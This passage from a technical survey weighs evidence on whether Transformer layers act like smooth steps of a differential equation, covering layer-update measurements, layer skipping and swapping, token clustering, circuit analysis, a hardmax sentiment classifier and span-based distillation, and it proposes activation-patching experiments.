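Small steps alone do not make a network follow a differential equation. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, worked out how far the two can drift apart. They write a network of $N$ layers with an explicit step size,

$$x_{n+1}=x_n+\frac1N f(x_n,\theta_n),$$

where $\theta_n$ stands for the weights of layer $n$. The matching differential equation has a velocity that equals $f(x,\theta_n)$ at time $n/N$ and changes smoothly in between. If $x(s)$ is its solution, then

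$$\left\|x_n-x\!\left(\tfrac nN\right)\right\|\le\frac{e^L-1}{2L}\cdot\frac{C}{N}$$

Here $C$ is the largest acceleration in the region the path crosses, and the velocities at two points differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them.

Adding layers makes $1/N$ smaller but can make $C$ larger. If neighbouring layers differ by a fixed amount, the velocity changes by that amount in time $1/N$, so the acceleration grows in proportion to $N$ and $C/N$ stays the same. The bound shrinks only if neighbouring layers become more alike as the network gets deeper.

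Sander and colleagues illustrate this with weights that alternate between 1 and −1, in a network where each layer's output is the square of its weight. Every layer adds $1/N$, so a network that starts at 0 ends at 1. To get a differential equation, they connect neighbouring weights with straight lines. Between two layers the weight then passes through every value from −1 to 1, and the average velocity is

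$$\frac12\int_{-1}^{1}\theta^2\,d\theta=\frac13$$

The equation therefore ends at ⅓ while the network ends at 1, whether there are ten layers or ten thousand.

The size of this gap depends on how one interpolates between layers. Interpolating the layers' outputs instead of their weights gives a velocity of 1 throughout, and the gap disappears. The layers in this example all do the same thing even though their weights look as different as possible, which is another reason to compare layers by what they do rather than by their weights.

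Sander and colleagues prove that training keeps neighbouring layers alike in networks with linear layers, provided the initial loss is small and neighbouring weights start within a distance proportional to $1/N$ of each other. Neighbouring layers then receive nearly the same gradient, so they stay close. The theorem does not cover ordinary Transformers, which start from independent random weights. Even a very deep network can depart from smooth motion. Sander and colleagues trained one 300-layer network to compute $x^2/2$ and another to compute $-x^2/2$. The paths were smooth in the first but crossed in the second, which solutions of a single differential equation cannot do.

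The bound also shows what to measure. Suppose that all steps have the same length $\delta$ and that each turns by an angle $\theta$ from the one before. The velocity, $N\delta$ in size, changes by $2N\delta\sin(\theta/2)$ per layer, so the acceleration is about $2N^2\delta\sin(\theta/2)$. The factor $(e^L-1)/L$ is never below 1. The bound is then at least

$$N\delta\,\sin(\theta/2),$$

which is the length of the whole path times $\sin(\theta/2)$. With turns of 10 degrees this comes to 9% of the path, and with right-angle turns to 71%. The true gap may be much smaller, but only gentle turns guarantee that it is.

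### How far each layer moves a token

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) measured attention and feed-forward updates separately in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten school mathematics problems. They divided the length of each update by the length of the hidden state it was added to. This ratio stays fairly steady through the first half of the model, then drops sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rises again in the last few layers.

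Part of this pattern comes from the architecture. The model normalizes the input of each sub-layer, so before training all sub-layers produce updates of about the same expected length, while the running sum keeps growing. If every update had length 1 and were at right angles to the sum so far, the sum would have length 10 after 100 sub-layers, and the next update would be a tenth as long. An untrained network would therefore also take small relative steps in its later layers, so small steps are weak evidence that training has produced a flow. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but Csordás and colleagues note that most training methods penalize large weights. However, the architecture alone cannot explain a sudden drop at the midpoint.

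The direction of the updates changes at the same depth. In the first layer, updates are nearly at right angles to the hidden state, so they mainly add something new. In the next few layers, they mostly point along the hidden state. Through the rest of the first half, they tend to point partly against it, which Csordás and colleagues interpret as erasing information. From around the middle onward, updates point partly along the hidden state again and strengthen what is already there.

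Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, looked at the length of the hidden state itself, in more than 30 language models. In most of the trained models it grows roughly exponentially with depth, whereas untrained models move tokens by equal distances per layer. Exponential growth is what the simplest linear equation, $dx/dt=ax$ with a constant $a$, would produce, and so it might suggest that the same motion continues through the whole model. But very different motions can produce the same growth. If an update has relative length $r$ and its cosine with the hidden state is $c$, the squared length grows by a factor of

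$$1+2rc+r^2$$

The factor is 1.08 both when $r=0.4$ and $c=-0.1$ and when $r=0.2$ and $c=0.1$. A model could thus switch from long steps that erase to short steps that strengthen, as Llama 3.1 70B seems to do, without any visible change in its rate of growth.

### Whether successive steps agree

Aubry and colleagues measure straightness by scaling every update to length 1, adding the updates together, and dividing the number of layers by the length of the sum. A straight path scores 1. The average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in the same models with random weights.

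If the $L$ steps were all at right angles to one another, the score would be $\sqrt L$, which is 5.7 for 32 layers. A model of that depth would be expected to have a score of 4.25 if each step turned about 73 degrees from the last in an otherwise random direction. Training makes the paths straighter, but they remain closer to a random walk than to a straight line. The score alone does not test smoothness, because a smooth path can curve. For example, a token that travelled once around a circle would end where it began and have an infinite score.

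Their main measurement, which they call coupling, comes closer to the condition on neighbouring layers. Nudge a token's hidden state slightly as it enters layer $l$, and the layer's update to that token changes slightly too. A matrix $J_l$, the Jacobian, relates the change in the update to the nudge. A singular value decomposition, $J_l=U_lS_lV_l^\top$, lists the directions to which the layer responds most strongly (the columns of $V_l$), the directions in which it responds ($U_l$) and the strengths of the responses ($S_l$). Aubry and colleagues then take the strongest directions of another layer, $l'$, and compute

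$$U_{l'}^\top J_l\,V_{l'}$$

If the two layers share their strongest directions, this matrix is nearly diagonal and close to $S_l$.

Different layers show this agreement in trained models but not in untrained ones. During the training of Pythia 12B, it became strongest between adjacent layers. A smoothly changing velocity would produce this pattern, since neighbouring layers would then respond to a small perturbation in nearly the same way. The method also avoids the weaknesses of comparing weights directly.

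However, coupling does not establish that neighbouring layers push a token in the same direction. One layer could have the velocity $-x$ and the next $-x+b$, where $b$ is a large constant vector. Their Jacobians are identical, but the first layer moves tokens toward the origin and the second moves them toward $b$. This may explain how strong coupling coexists with such crooked paths. The measurement also covers only the strongest directions, typically ten or a tenth of the total.

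Models with more coupling also score higher on benchmarks. Across models, coupling accounts for 80% of the variance in average score, and it predicts the score better than parameter count, depth or width. Aubry and colleagues suggest that simple paths may help a model generalize. But coupling and accuracy both rise during training, so more or better training could raise both without one causing the other.

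### Paths that average over texts or tokens

In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of pieces of 50 tokens each and ran them through GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 1,024 numbers per hidden state. They followed the hidden state of only the last token in each piece, from which the model predicts the next word. The paths of these hidden states through the layers form a tight bundle, which rotates and stretches a little at each layer. About 256 directions per layer are enough to recover most of the model's prediction, but these directions turn with depth, so the paths lie in a curved region rather than a fixed 256-dimensional subspace.

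Because the bundle changes so regularly, Sarfati and colleagues could approximate a token's motion from time $t$ to a later time $t+\tau$ by a rotation, a stretch and a second rotation, plus a random term $w$:

$$x(t+\tau)=R(t+\tau)\,\Lambda(t,\tau)\,R(t)^\top x(t)+w(t,\tau)$$

They describe the result as a kind of diffusive process. This is a third sense of diffusion, distinct from Lu and colleagues' interaction and from the spreading that repulsive attention produces. GPT-2's computation is deterministic, so the random term stands for everything that a linear map of the token's own position fails to predict, including whatever attention brings in from the other 49 tokens. The diffusive model therefore describes the statistics of the tokens as a group well, but leaves out the interaction between them that the particle view is about. The average path of the tokens can also be smooth even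 if their individual paths are not.

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured turning angles directly in GPT-2 small, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They used 150 short prompts in five groups of 30. The mean angle between one layer's displacement and the next depended on the type of prompt:

| Model | Layers | Multi-step reasoning | Small changes of wording |
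|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 0.78 radians (45°) | 0.31 radians (18°) |
| TinyLlama | 22 | 0.83 radians (48°) | 0.29 radians (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28 | 0.71 radians (41°) | 0.27 radians (15°) |

Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 radians. In untrained models, curvature differed by less than 0.05 radians between prompt types. Pandey and colleagues suggest that curvature reflects how much computation a task requires.

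These turns are much gentler than the 73 degrees that the straightness scores imply, and averaging is a likely reason. For prompts of several tokens, Pandey and colleagues track the average of all the tokens' hidden states at each layer, which can follow a much smoother path than any single token does. Suppose that every layer pushes all tokens by the same vector of length 1 and also gives each token its own random push of length 2, at right angles to everything else. The cosine between a single token's successive steps is then $1/(1+4)=0.2$, a turn of 78 degrees. In an average over ten tokens, the random pushes largely cancel, so the cosine rises to $1/(1+0.4)=0.71$ and the turn shrinks to 44 degrees.

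Averaging hidden states across tokens also hides how the tokens interact. In the earlier two-token example, attention halves the gap between the tokens but leaves their mean unchanged, so the mean alone would not show that attention had any effect. The study therefore provides little evidence about Lu and colleagues' division of the motion into two parts. Its comparison between types of prompt is also weaker because, for prompts about a single word, the study uses only that word's hidden state, so the groups may differ in how much averaging took place.

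The steps are not small even on these averaged paths. In GPT-2, the cosine between the hidden states before and after a layer is 0.35 to 0.55 in the first quarter of the model, 0.70 to 0.85 in the middle half and 0.60 to 0.70 in the last quarter. A cosine of 0.85 requires an update at least 53% as long as the hidden state before the layer. Untrained models had cosines above 0.92 throughout, so by this measure training made the steps longer.

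All of these figures should be treated with caution. The caption of the study's graph on words with two meanings refers to "mock data" and gives a final value of 0.666, almost the same as the 0.67 that the text presents as a measurement on GPT-2. Pandey and colleagues also note that their findings are correlations in small models.

### Skipping and swapping layers

If layers are short steps of a flow, swapping two neighbouring layers should change the output much less than removing one. Swapping successive layers with displacements $A(x)$ and $B(x)$ changes the output by only about $B'A-A'B$, where $B'A$ is the change in $B$ when the token moves by $A$.

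Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tried removing and swapping layers at every depth in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining, and tested them on a million tokens of text. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. In the middle layers, swapping did less harm than removal, as the particle view predicts. The changes also did less harm in models with more layers, which fits the idea that a deeper model takes shorter steps. Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found that the middle layers of trained models are surprisingly uniform, and that models still work on some types of problem when these layers are skipped, reordered or run in parallel.

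Another explanation fits these results about as well. Residual connections let a signal bypass any layer, so a network may behave like a collection of shallower networks that jointly produce the output. Removing one of them then does little harm, and their order hardly matters. Lad and colleagues favour this explanation for the robustness they found. In the formula above, $B'A$ is small whenever the second layer's update barely depends on what the first one added, even if the steps are long.

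The two accounts disagree about whether neighbouring layers do nearly the same thing. They do in a smooth flow, but layers acting as voters may each do something different. Replacing a layer with a copy of its neighbour would test this, since in a flow the copy should work almost as well as the original. Lauga and colleagues copied only a quarter of the way between neighbours in their 12-layer model, which shows that they did not expect a full copy to work that well.

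To measure how much layers depend on one another, Csordás and colleagues skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time and recorded how much each later layer's update changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later updates considerably, while skipping one in the second half changed them little but affected the model's final prediction about as much as skipping an earlier one. The later layers thus make useful corrections that barely depend on each other, which is closer to voting than to a motion in which each step continues the last. In the first half, some layers depend directly on the output of particular earlier layers, which are not always nearby. This long-range dependence is compatible with a smooth flow, since a token's velocity can depend on anything stored in its position, but it suggests that some layers have distinct functions.

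### The first and last layers

This tolerance does not extend to the first layer. Lad and colleagues found that removing or swapping it ruins the predictions, and *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it is the only layer whose removal noticeably raises perplexity. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the initial lookup of token vectors. This is literally true of the first feed-forward sub-layer in Pythia. Pythia runs the attention and feed-forward sub-layers of each layer in parallel, so this sub-layer receives the token's starting vector before any other token has influenced it.

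The effect of swapping layers at the end of the stack varies more between models. Swapping the last two layers breaks Pythia but leaves most of GPT-2's predictions intact. In all 11 models that Lad and colleagues examined, the norm of the feed-forward outputs grows with depth and is largest in the final layers. These layers also contain the most "suppression neurons", feed-forward units that lower the probability of particular next tokens. Lad and colleagues suspect that order matters at both ends of the stack because the changes there are so large.

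In the bound of Sander and colleagues, $C$ is the largest acceleration anywhere on the path, so one abrupt layer is enough to make the bound useless for the whole model. The bound could still be informative for the middle layers alone, with the hidden state after the first few layers as the starting position. A smooth flow therefore most plausibly describes only the middle layers, with separate maps for the layers before and after them. In Llama 3.1 70B, the change at the midpoint would divide even the middle layers into two parts.

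Some evidence supports treating relative depth as time. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the deeper, separately trained Qwen 2.5 14B. The maps worked best between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer a third of the way up one model corresponds to a layer a third of the way up the other. Under the particle view, two models that follow the same motion should match in this way. But so should any two models that begin with the same tokens and end with similar predictions, because their early layers would resemble each other, as would their late layers. A linear map can also fit well despite large differences between the models, since it may rotate and stretch the hidden states in any way that improves the fit. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models share a sequence of stages than that they share a differential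 equation.

### Interaction weakens with depth

Lad and colleagues found that the ratio of the length of attention's output to that of the feed-forward output is high in early layers and lower in later ones, apart from a rise in GPT-2's final layer. Early layers also give a larger share of their attention to the five preceding tokens. In Lu and colleagues' terms, diffusion is strongest near the input, and convection becomes more important with depth. Press and colleagues' sandwich models fit the same pattern, since they did better with extra attention at the start and extra feed-forward computation at the end.

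The length of attention's output is a poor measure of whether tokens respond to one another's movements, because attention also passes on a token's own value. Csordás and colleagues tested the response directly by skipping a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measuring the effect on the tokens after it. The effect was clear for layers in the first half of the model and almost absent for those in the second half, except for a few special layers at the very top.

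Later tokens may still attend to earlier ones in those layers, but how the earlier tokens move there hardly matters. Each new particle moves as if the earlier particles had stopped halfway through the model. For the second half of such a model, the coupled equation for all the tokens reduces approximately to a separate equation for each token, with the others held fixed.

Csordás and colleagues applied the model's final output map to the hidden states of intermediate layers, a technique called the logit lens, to see which next token the model would predict if it stopped there. These early predictions begin to approach the final one at about the depth where the updates shrink and change sign. Lad and colleagues saw a similar change near the middle of GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models. The second half of a model thus appears to use much of its computation to predict the next token at each position,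 which it can do separately for each one.

This shift also seems to happen at the same depth whatever the input. Csordás and colleagues calculated the average depth of the layers that influence later tokens, and found that it stayed the same as mathematics problems became harder and as questions required more steps. Pandey and colleagues' finding that reasoning bends the path more is consistent with this, because a path can bend more sharply within the same layers.

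### Clustering in trained models

The best-known measurement of clustering was made on ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer and so comes close to the assumptions of the clustering theorems. Rigollet reproduces histograms of the inner products between every pair of tokens in ALBERT XLarge at layers 0, 5, 30 and 48. The values move steadily toward 1 as the tokens increasingly point in the same direction.

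However, inner products can be near 1 either because the differences between tokens shrink or because all the tokens acquire a large common vector. If each token is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, and all these vectors are orthogonal, the cosine between any two tokens is $9/10$. The tokens are close together on the sphere, but a later layer can still distinguish them easily, because the cosine is 0 once the shared vector is subtracted. Repeating the measurement after subtracting the average token would separate the two cases.

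Evidence from models with different weights in each layer is more limited. Pham and colleagues trained a 24-layer language model on WikiText-103 and constrained its attention matrices to be positive or negative definite, as their theory requires. When they left out normalization and the feed-forward sub-layers, the tokens shrank toward zero or grew without limit, as the theory predicts for each choice of signs. In the complete model, tokens in the later layers formed groups that moved in similar directions. This shows that tokens can cluster even with feed-forward layers and normalization. But the constraints favoured clustering, and the groups appear in a two-dimensional projection, which can make distant points look close. Pham and colleagues also studied GPT-2, which has no such constraints, and its tokens diverged when they removed its normalization and feed-forward layers. Removing those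 parts changes what a trained model computes, so this result is better evidence about GPT-2's attention matrices than about GPT-2 itself.

Two other findings resemble clustering but do not show that tokens attract each other. Pandey and colleagues report that prompts with related meanings, such as those about animals, move closer together in the middle and later layers, and they compare this to attraction toward a common point. But the model processes each prompt separately, so tokens from different prompts cannot attend to or attract each other. If their paths converge, it is because the same learned functions send similar inputs to similar places. Zhang and colleagues find groups among the hidden states of successive generated tokens at the final layer. These groups lie along a horizontal path, across tokens rather than layers, so they would look the same whether the tokens had drawn together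 over the layers or had been close from the beginning.

Isobe and colleagues' theorem more specifically predicts that tokens in trained networks gather early, stay together through most of the layers and spread out again near the end. The existing histograms from ALBERT, which uses the same weights in every layer, cannot show whether language models with separate weights do this. One could test this by comparing the tokens of a single text with one another at every layer, before and after removing the vector they share.

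## What the particle view explains about a model's internals and what it misses

Interpretability research studies how a trained model computes its answers, often by looking for circuits, small sets of a network's parts that together produce one behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that other descriptions are possible. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the hidden states of recurrent networks into groups and described each network as a machine that moves from one group to another as it reads a sentence. The particle view also describes a model in terms of states and motion, so it's reasonable to ask what it reveals about a particular model that circuits do not.

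### Attention as the movement of information

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small language models with at most two layers, all of them attention. They call the running sum of a token's starting vector and every later update its residual stream. If a head has the value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$, it adds this to the stream of token $i$:

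$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

The same expression is the head's share of the interaction term $F$ in Lu and colleagues' equation. Elhage and colleagues interpret it as moving information from the streams of other tokens into the stream of token $i$. The queries and keys determine where the information comes from, and the product $W_OW_V$ determines which information moves and in what form.

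These two parts can be studied separately. If we record the attention weights in one run of an attention-only model and hold them fixed in a second, the next-token scores become a linear function of the input tokens. In the particle view, this makes attention a linear flow on a fixed graph.

### Copying heads and attraction

Many heads in these models copy: when they attend to a word, they raise the probability that the same word comes next. To detect this, Elhage and colleagues multiplied a head's matrices by the one that turns words into vectors, $W_E$, and the one that turns vectors into scores for words, $W_U$:

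$$M=W_U\,W_OW_V\,W_E$$

Each entry of $M$ shows how much attending to one word raises the score of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 words, $M$ has some 2.5 billion entries, so its eigenvalues serve as a summary. A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but in a one-layer model with 12 heads, ten heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, which suggests that these heads copy the words they attend to.

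Positive eigenvalues of the value matrix also make tokens attract each other. Tong and colleagues found attracting heads near the output of their own model, and they compare this attraction to copying. The two do not match exactly, because only copying depends on the vocabulary matrices. $M$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as $W_OW_V\,(W_EW_U)$, so copying and attraction coincide if $W_EW_U$ is close to a positive multiple of the identity. If $W_EW_U$ were $-I$, a head that pulled one token toward another would make the model less likely to repeat the second token's word.

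Both interpretations also share a loophole. Elhage and colleagues warn that a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some words' own scores. One example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1&-3\\2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, but attending to the first word lowers that word's score by 1. Used as a value matrix, it would also push two tokens further apart if they differed only in the first coordinate.

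Some heads have large negative eigenvalues and attend mainly to the current token. Elhage and colleagues suspect that these heads delete information to make room for more. In particle terms, such a head shrinks part of the token's own vector rather than repelling other tokens, because the token barely interacts with them.

### What only circuits name

A hidden state is a sum of many updates. Lu and colleagues' equation uses only the sum, because a particle's velocity depends on its position, not its earlier path. A circuits analysis treats each update separately, which lets researchers trace a prediction back to particular heads.

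Suppose a text contains "Ralph Waldo" and later "Ralph" again. In a two-layer model, a head in the first layer can add to "Waldo" the information that "Ralph" came before it. At the second "Ralph", a head in the next layer uses that information to attend to "Waldo" and copy it. Elhage and colleagues call the second head an induction head, and found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers. The particle view can describe both steps as one token moving toward another, but it does not explain why the second "Ralph" attends to "Waldo", because that depends on what the first head added and on whether the second head's keys reflect it.

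Circuit analysis can also predict specific mistakes. In a one-layer model, a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise that of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the vector it moves from "keep" is the same whichever token receives it. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors. The particle equation contains the same restriction, since $Vx_j$ does not depend on $i$, but we cannot tell from the equation alone which words it will affect.

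The circuits account also has a large gap. Elhage and colleagues left out feed-forward layers and layer normalization, and acknowledge that they had much less success in understanding feed-forward layers. Most clustering theorems omit feed-forward layers too, so both approaches are weakest on the part of the model that Lu and colleagues call convection.

### Leader words in a sentiment classifier

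In one small model, the particle view does identify individual words and their effects. Alcalde, Fantuzzi and Zuazua (2024), in *Clustering in Pure-Attention Hardmax Transformers and Its Role in Sentiment Analysis*, replaced softmax with hardmax, which gives all of a token's attention to whichever token has the highest score, or splits it equally in a tie. Let $C_i$ be the set of top-scoring tokens for token $i$. Each layer moves token $i$ a fraction $s$ of the way toward their average:

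$$z_i^{\text{new}}=z_i+\frac{s}{|C_i|}\sum_{j\in C_i}(z_j-z_i)$$

The parameter $s$ is learned in training and lies between 0 and 1. The update that uses $s$ is the smoothing step of ordinary attention without the growth that accompanies it. With identity query and key matrices, each token $i$ follows the token with the largest component in the direction of token $i$. A leader is a token that attends only to itself at some layer.

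Alcalde and colleagues proved that every token converges to one of finitely many points as the number of layers grows. Some tokens, called leaders, stop after a finite number of layers, each at a different corner of a convex shape. The other tokens gather at these corners or at certain points on the shape's faces. The proof assumes that the tokens start at different, nonzero positions and that the score matrix is symmetric and positive definite.

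Consider a review with three words, "amazing" at $(3,0)$, "film" at $(1,0.5)$ and "plot" at $(0,-2)$, and let $s=\tfrac12$. "Amazing" scores 9 with itself, 3 with "film" and 0 with "plot", so it is a leader. "Plot" is also a leader because it scores highest with itself. "Film" scores 3 with "amazing" but only 1.25 with itself, so each layer moves it halfway to "amazing", first to $(2,0.25)$ and then to $(2.5,0.125)$. After eight layers, only 1/256 of the original gap remains. The average of the three tokens moves from $(1.33,-0.5)$ to almost $(2,-0.67)$ because it now effectively counts "amazing" twice.

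The classifier labels a review according to which side of a learned boundary this average falls on. Alcalde and colleagues trained it on 35,000 IMDb film reviews and tested it on another 15,000, with every review cut or padded to 128 words. The model has eight attention layers that share one rule, and no feed-forward layers. Training adjusts only the word vectors, the step size and the boundary. The model classified about 80% of the test reviews correctly with each word represented by two numbers, and about 90% with 16.

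The leaders are easy to inspect. In one positive review they include "amazing" and "torture", and in one negative review they include "perfect" and "Avoid". Across the test set, the most frequent influential leaders are "great", "worst", "waste", "love" and "awful". But that list covers only correctly classified reviews and leaders far from the boundary between positive and negative. This selection favours words about sentiment.

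Alcalde and colleagues conclude that clustering captures context by gathering unimportant words around important ones. The number of leaders makes this less convincing:

| Numbers per word | Average leaders per review | Share of the 128 positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5% |
| 4 | 19.3 | 15% |
| 8 | 49.9 | 39% |
| 16 | 75.4 | 59% |

At least 99.5% of these leaders are leaders from the start, so they never move. In the most accurate model, attention therefore leaves more than half of the positions unchanged. A version without attention would average the word vectors. Each word's effect on the result would be a single number, and longer vectors would not let the model express anything new. The rise in accuracy from 80% to 90% could thus mean that longer vectors let more words escape the clustering. Alcalde and colleagues don't report a version without attention, so the benefit of attention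 is unknown.

The model also has no positional encoding, so shuffling the words of a review does not change its answer, and "context" means which other words the review contains. The study still shows that a theorem about clusters can help us interpret a trained attention model word by word, but the model has one head, a value matrix proportional to the identity and no feed-forward layers. Alcalde and colleagues list all three restrictions among their open problems.

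### Centres of mass for distilling language models

The particle view has also inspired a method for distillation, which trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The two models often split text into tokens differently, so there is no obvious way to match their hidden states. For example, one might split "distillation" into "dist" and "illation", and the other into "distill" and "ation".

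Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SRA*, match longer pieces of text instead. Their program finds the places where both models end a token and treats the text between two such places as a span. Each span is a cluster of particles, represented by its centre of mass:

$$C=\sum_{t\in\text{span}} w_t H_t$$

$H_t$ is the token's hidden state at the final layer. The token's "mass" $w_t$ is the attention from the text's last token to this token at that layer, summed over all heads and rescaled. Training brings the student's centres close in direction to the teacher's, after a learned linear map between their spaces. It also preserves the angles between spans and matches the two models' predictions for each span over the words the models share.

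Dao and colleagues tested the students on five sets of instructions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100. The table compares average scores with those of DSKD, the best of the earlier methods they tested.

| Teacher and student | Student without a teacher | DSKD | SRA | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-1.8B, GPT-2 120M | 12.74 | 15.35 | 17.97 | 23.19 |
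| Qwen1.5-1.8B, GPT-2 340M | 13.62 | 15.57 | 18.10 | 23.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 1.5B | 16.79 | 19.27 | 20.99 | 26.07 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, OPT-2.7B | 18.62 | 20.15 | 20.92 | 26.07 |
| Mistral-7B, TinyLlama-1.1B | 18.76 | 21.33 | 22.52 | 25.91 |

The gains are consistent, ranging from 0.8 to 2.6 points. The method also worked best when teacher and student used the same tokens, with 19.24 points compared with 17.03 for the next method. But the results say little about particle motion. Dao and colleagues argue that distillation should transfer the way the tokens move from layer to layer, yet their method matches positions only at the final layer. When they matched more layers for the smallest student, its score fell:

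| Layers whose hidden states the student matches | Average score |
|---|---|
| None, only the predictions for spans | 17.10 |
| The last layer | 17.97 |
| The last three layers | 15.45 |
| The last five layers | 15.20 |

Dao and colleagues suspect that the two architectures differ too much in their intermediate layers. If both models approximated the same motion, matching more of it should have helped. In the first row, span predictions alone account for about two thirds of the gain over DSKD.

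The physical reason for using a centre of mass does not carry over to attention either. In mechanics, the centre of mass is useful because the forces that particles exert on one another cancel in pairs, so internal forces cannot move it. Attention has no such rule, and under a causal mask, influence between tokens runs only from earlier to later. Dao and colleagues instead use the fact that the centre of a large cluster is a weighted average of the centres of its parts, which holds for any weighted average. The weighting does seem to matter, because the smallest student scored below 16 when they removed it from either the centres or the training objective.

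### An equation that fits every such network

Lu and colleagues' equation fits every residual network with these two sub-layers, trained or not, so the fit is not a discovery about trained models. But circuits research also begins by rewriting the same arithmetic, and Elhage and colleagues describe their formulation as "mathematically equivalent" to the usual one. A formulation should be judged by what it helps people find. Theirs led to induction heads and predictable errors, while the particle view led to the Macaron layer, the clustering theorems and the leader model.

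A related objection is that many differential equations have solutions that pass through the same hidden states. *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* shows that even the equation built from a network's own weights may change with the network's depth. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) partly answers the objection for networks whose layer weights all come from one sufficiently smooth function of depth, though ordinary Transformers are not built this way. When the weights meet this condition, the matching equation has a unique solution, and the final hidden state of a network with $L$ layers differs from that solution by at most a constant divided by $L$.

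Circuit explanations may not be unique either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions and checked every candidate explanation. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A program can compute this as "either, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues found many circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and more than one algorithm that matched the network's internal states under intervention.

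They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it predicts what a model does or helps people control it. By that standard, the particle view can coexist with other accounts. However, a proposed circuit can fail these tests, while an equation whose $F$ and $G$ are copied from the network always reproduces it. To meet the same standard, the particle view must add a claim that could be false, for example that tokens cluster or that neighbouring layers act alike.

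### Where the learned content is

Everything a model has learned about language is in its weights, but Lu and colleagues' equation doesn't specify the functions those weights define. For example, if a model has separate input and output matrices, swapping the output matrix's rows for "Warsaw" and "Vienna" makes it answer "Vienna" wherever it would have answered "Warsaw". Every token still follows exactly the same path through the layers, so no measurement of distances, speeds or clusters could detect the swap.

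Pandey and colleagues give what is probably the best defence of the particle view, that it and circuit analysis answer different questions. Circuit analysis identifies the components responsible for a behaviour, while the geometry of paths describes what all the components do together. The two can also be combined. Circuit analysis specifies the form of $F$ head by head, and motion through space becomes interpretable once someone knows what the directions mean. The leader model is interpretable in this way because its output depends on one direction and each leader is a word. Tong and colleagues' Lyapunov values provide a partial interpretation of a larger model, because they rank earlier words by influence but do not identify which feature of a word has that influence.

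### Clusters at infinite depth

The clustering theorems make claims that could be false of real models. Tong and colleagues object that models that collapse tokens into a few points could not flexibly predict many different next tokens. *Homogenized Transformers* (2026) questions whether clusters survive when layers have different weights and their combined effect may be chaotic. Its own model gives each layer and head different random weights, but this describes a Transformer only before training, because training creates correlations between layers.

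One reply, based on the metastable states that Rigollet describes, is that a network of ordinary depth might stop while its tokens are still in several groups. Alcalde and colleagues instead prove their theorem directly for Transformers with separate layers because, they note, the link between these and continuous models still lacks a rigorous justification. In their examples, eight layers were enough to come close to the final arrangement. Hardmax also rules out slow mergers, since clusters stay fixed once they form. These replies show that clustering can matter at finite depth, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in a large language model.

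### Testing the two accounts on a fact about a person

Few experiments change a model to test whether a token's closeness to other tokens affects the answer. Researchers have skipped, swapped and rewired layers, but those experiments test whether layers behave like small steps. Pandey and colleagues say that causal claims would require activation patching, which replaces an internal vector in one run with the corresponding vector from another.

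A model that completes "Marie Curie was born in the city of" with "Warsaw" plausibly uses a three-stage circuit. Early attention combines the two parts of the name at "Curie". Feed-forward layers then add facts about her at that token. A later head at "of" attends to "Curie" and moves the birthplace into the final token's stream. The second stage is consistent with earlier work, cited by Pandey and colleagues, that traced factual recall to particular feed-forward layers.

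Lu and colleagues' equation alone predicts only that the information reaches the token "of" through attention, which the architecture guarantees. A clustering hypothesis adds that the token "Curie" acts as a leader and that the answer depends on how close "of" comes to it.

To compare the two, run the same sentence with "Albert Einstein", for which the answer is "Ulm". Then return to the Curie sentence and change the hidden state of "of" just after the suspected head, in one of three ways:

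1. Replace what the head wrote with what it wrote in the Einstein run.
2. Move the token the same distance toward the hidden state of "Einstein", but only in directions that the head cannot write to.
3. Move it the same distance in a random direction.

If the circuit is right, the first change should turn "Warsaw" into "Ulm" and the other two should do little. The first change could work even if it barely moves the token. For example, adding a change of length 5 at right angles to a hidden state of length 100 turns it by only 3 degrees. If closeness determines the answer, the second change should work about as well as the first whenever it brings the token equally close to "Einstein". If no single head can change the answer but replacing the outputs of many heads together does, the fact is spread across the layer, and describing the motion those heads produce together might be simpler than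 listing them.

A second experiment would test smoothness. It would replace the hidden state of "Curie" with that of "Einstein" at one layer, let the model continue, and repeat this for every layer. If one head moves the birthplace, the replacement should abruptly stop having an effect after that head's layer, whereas in a smooth flow the effect should fade over many layers. A gradual decline would be harder to interpret, because several heads in different layers could produce the same curve by each moving part of the information.
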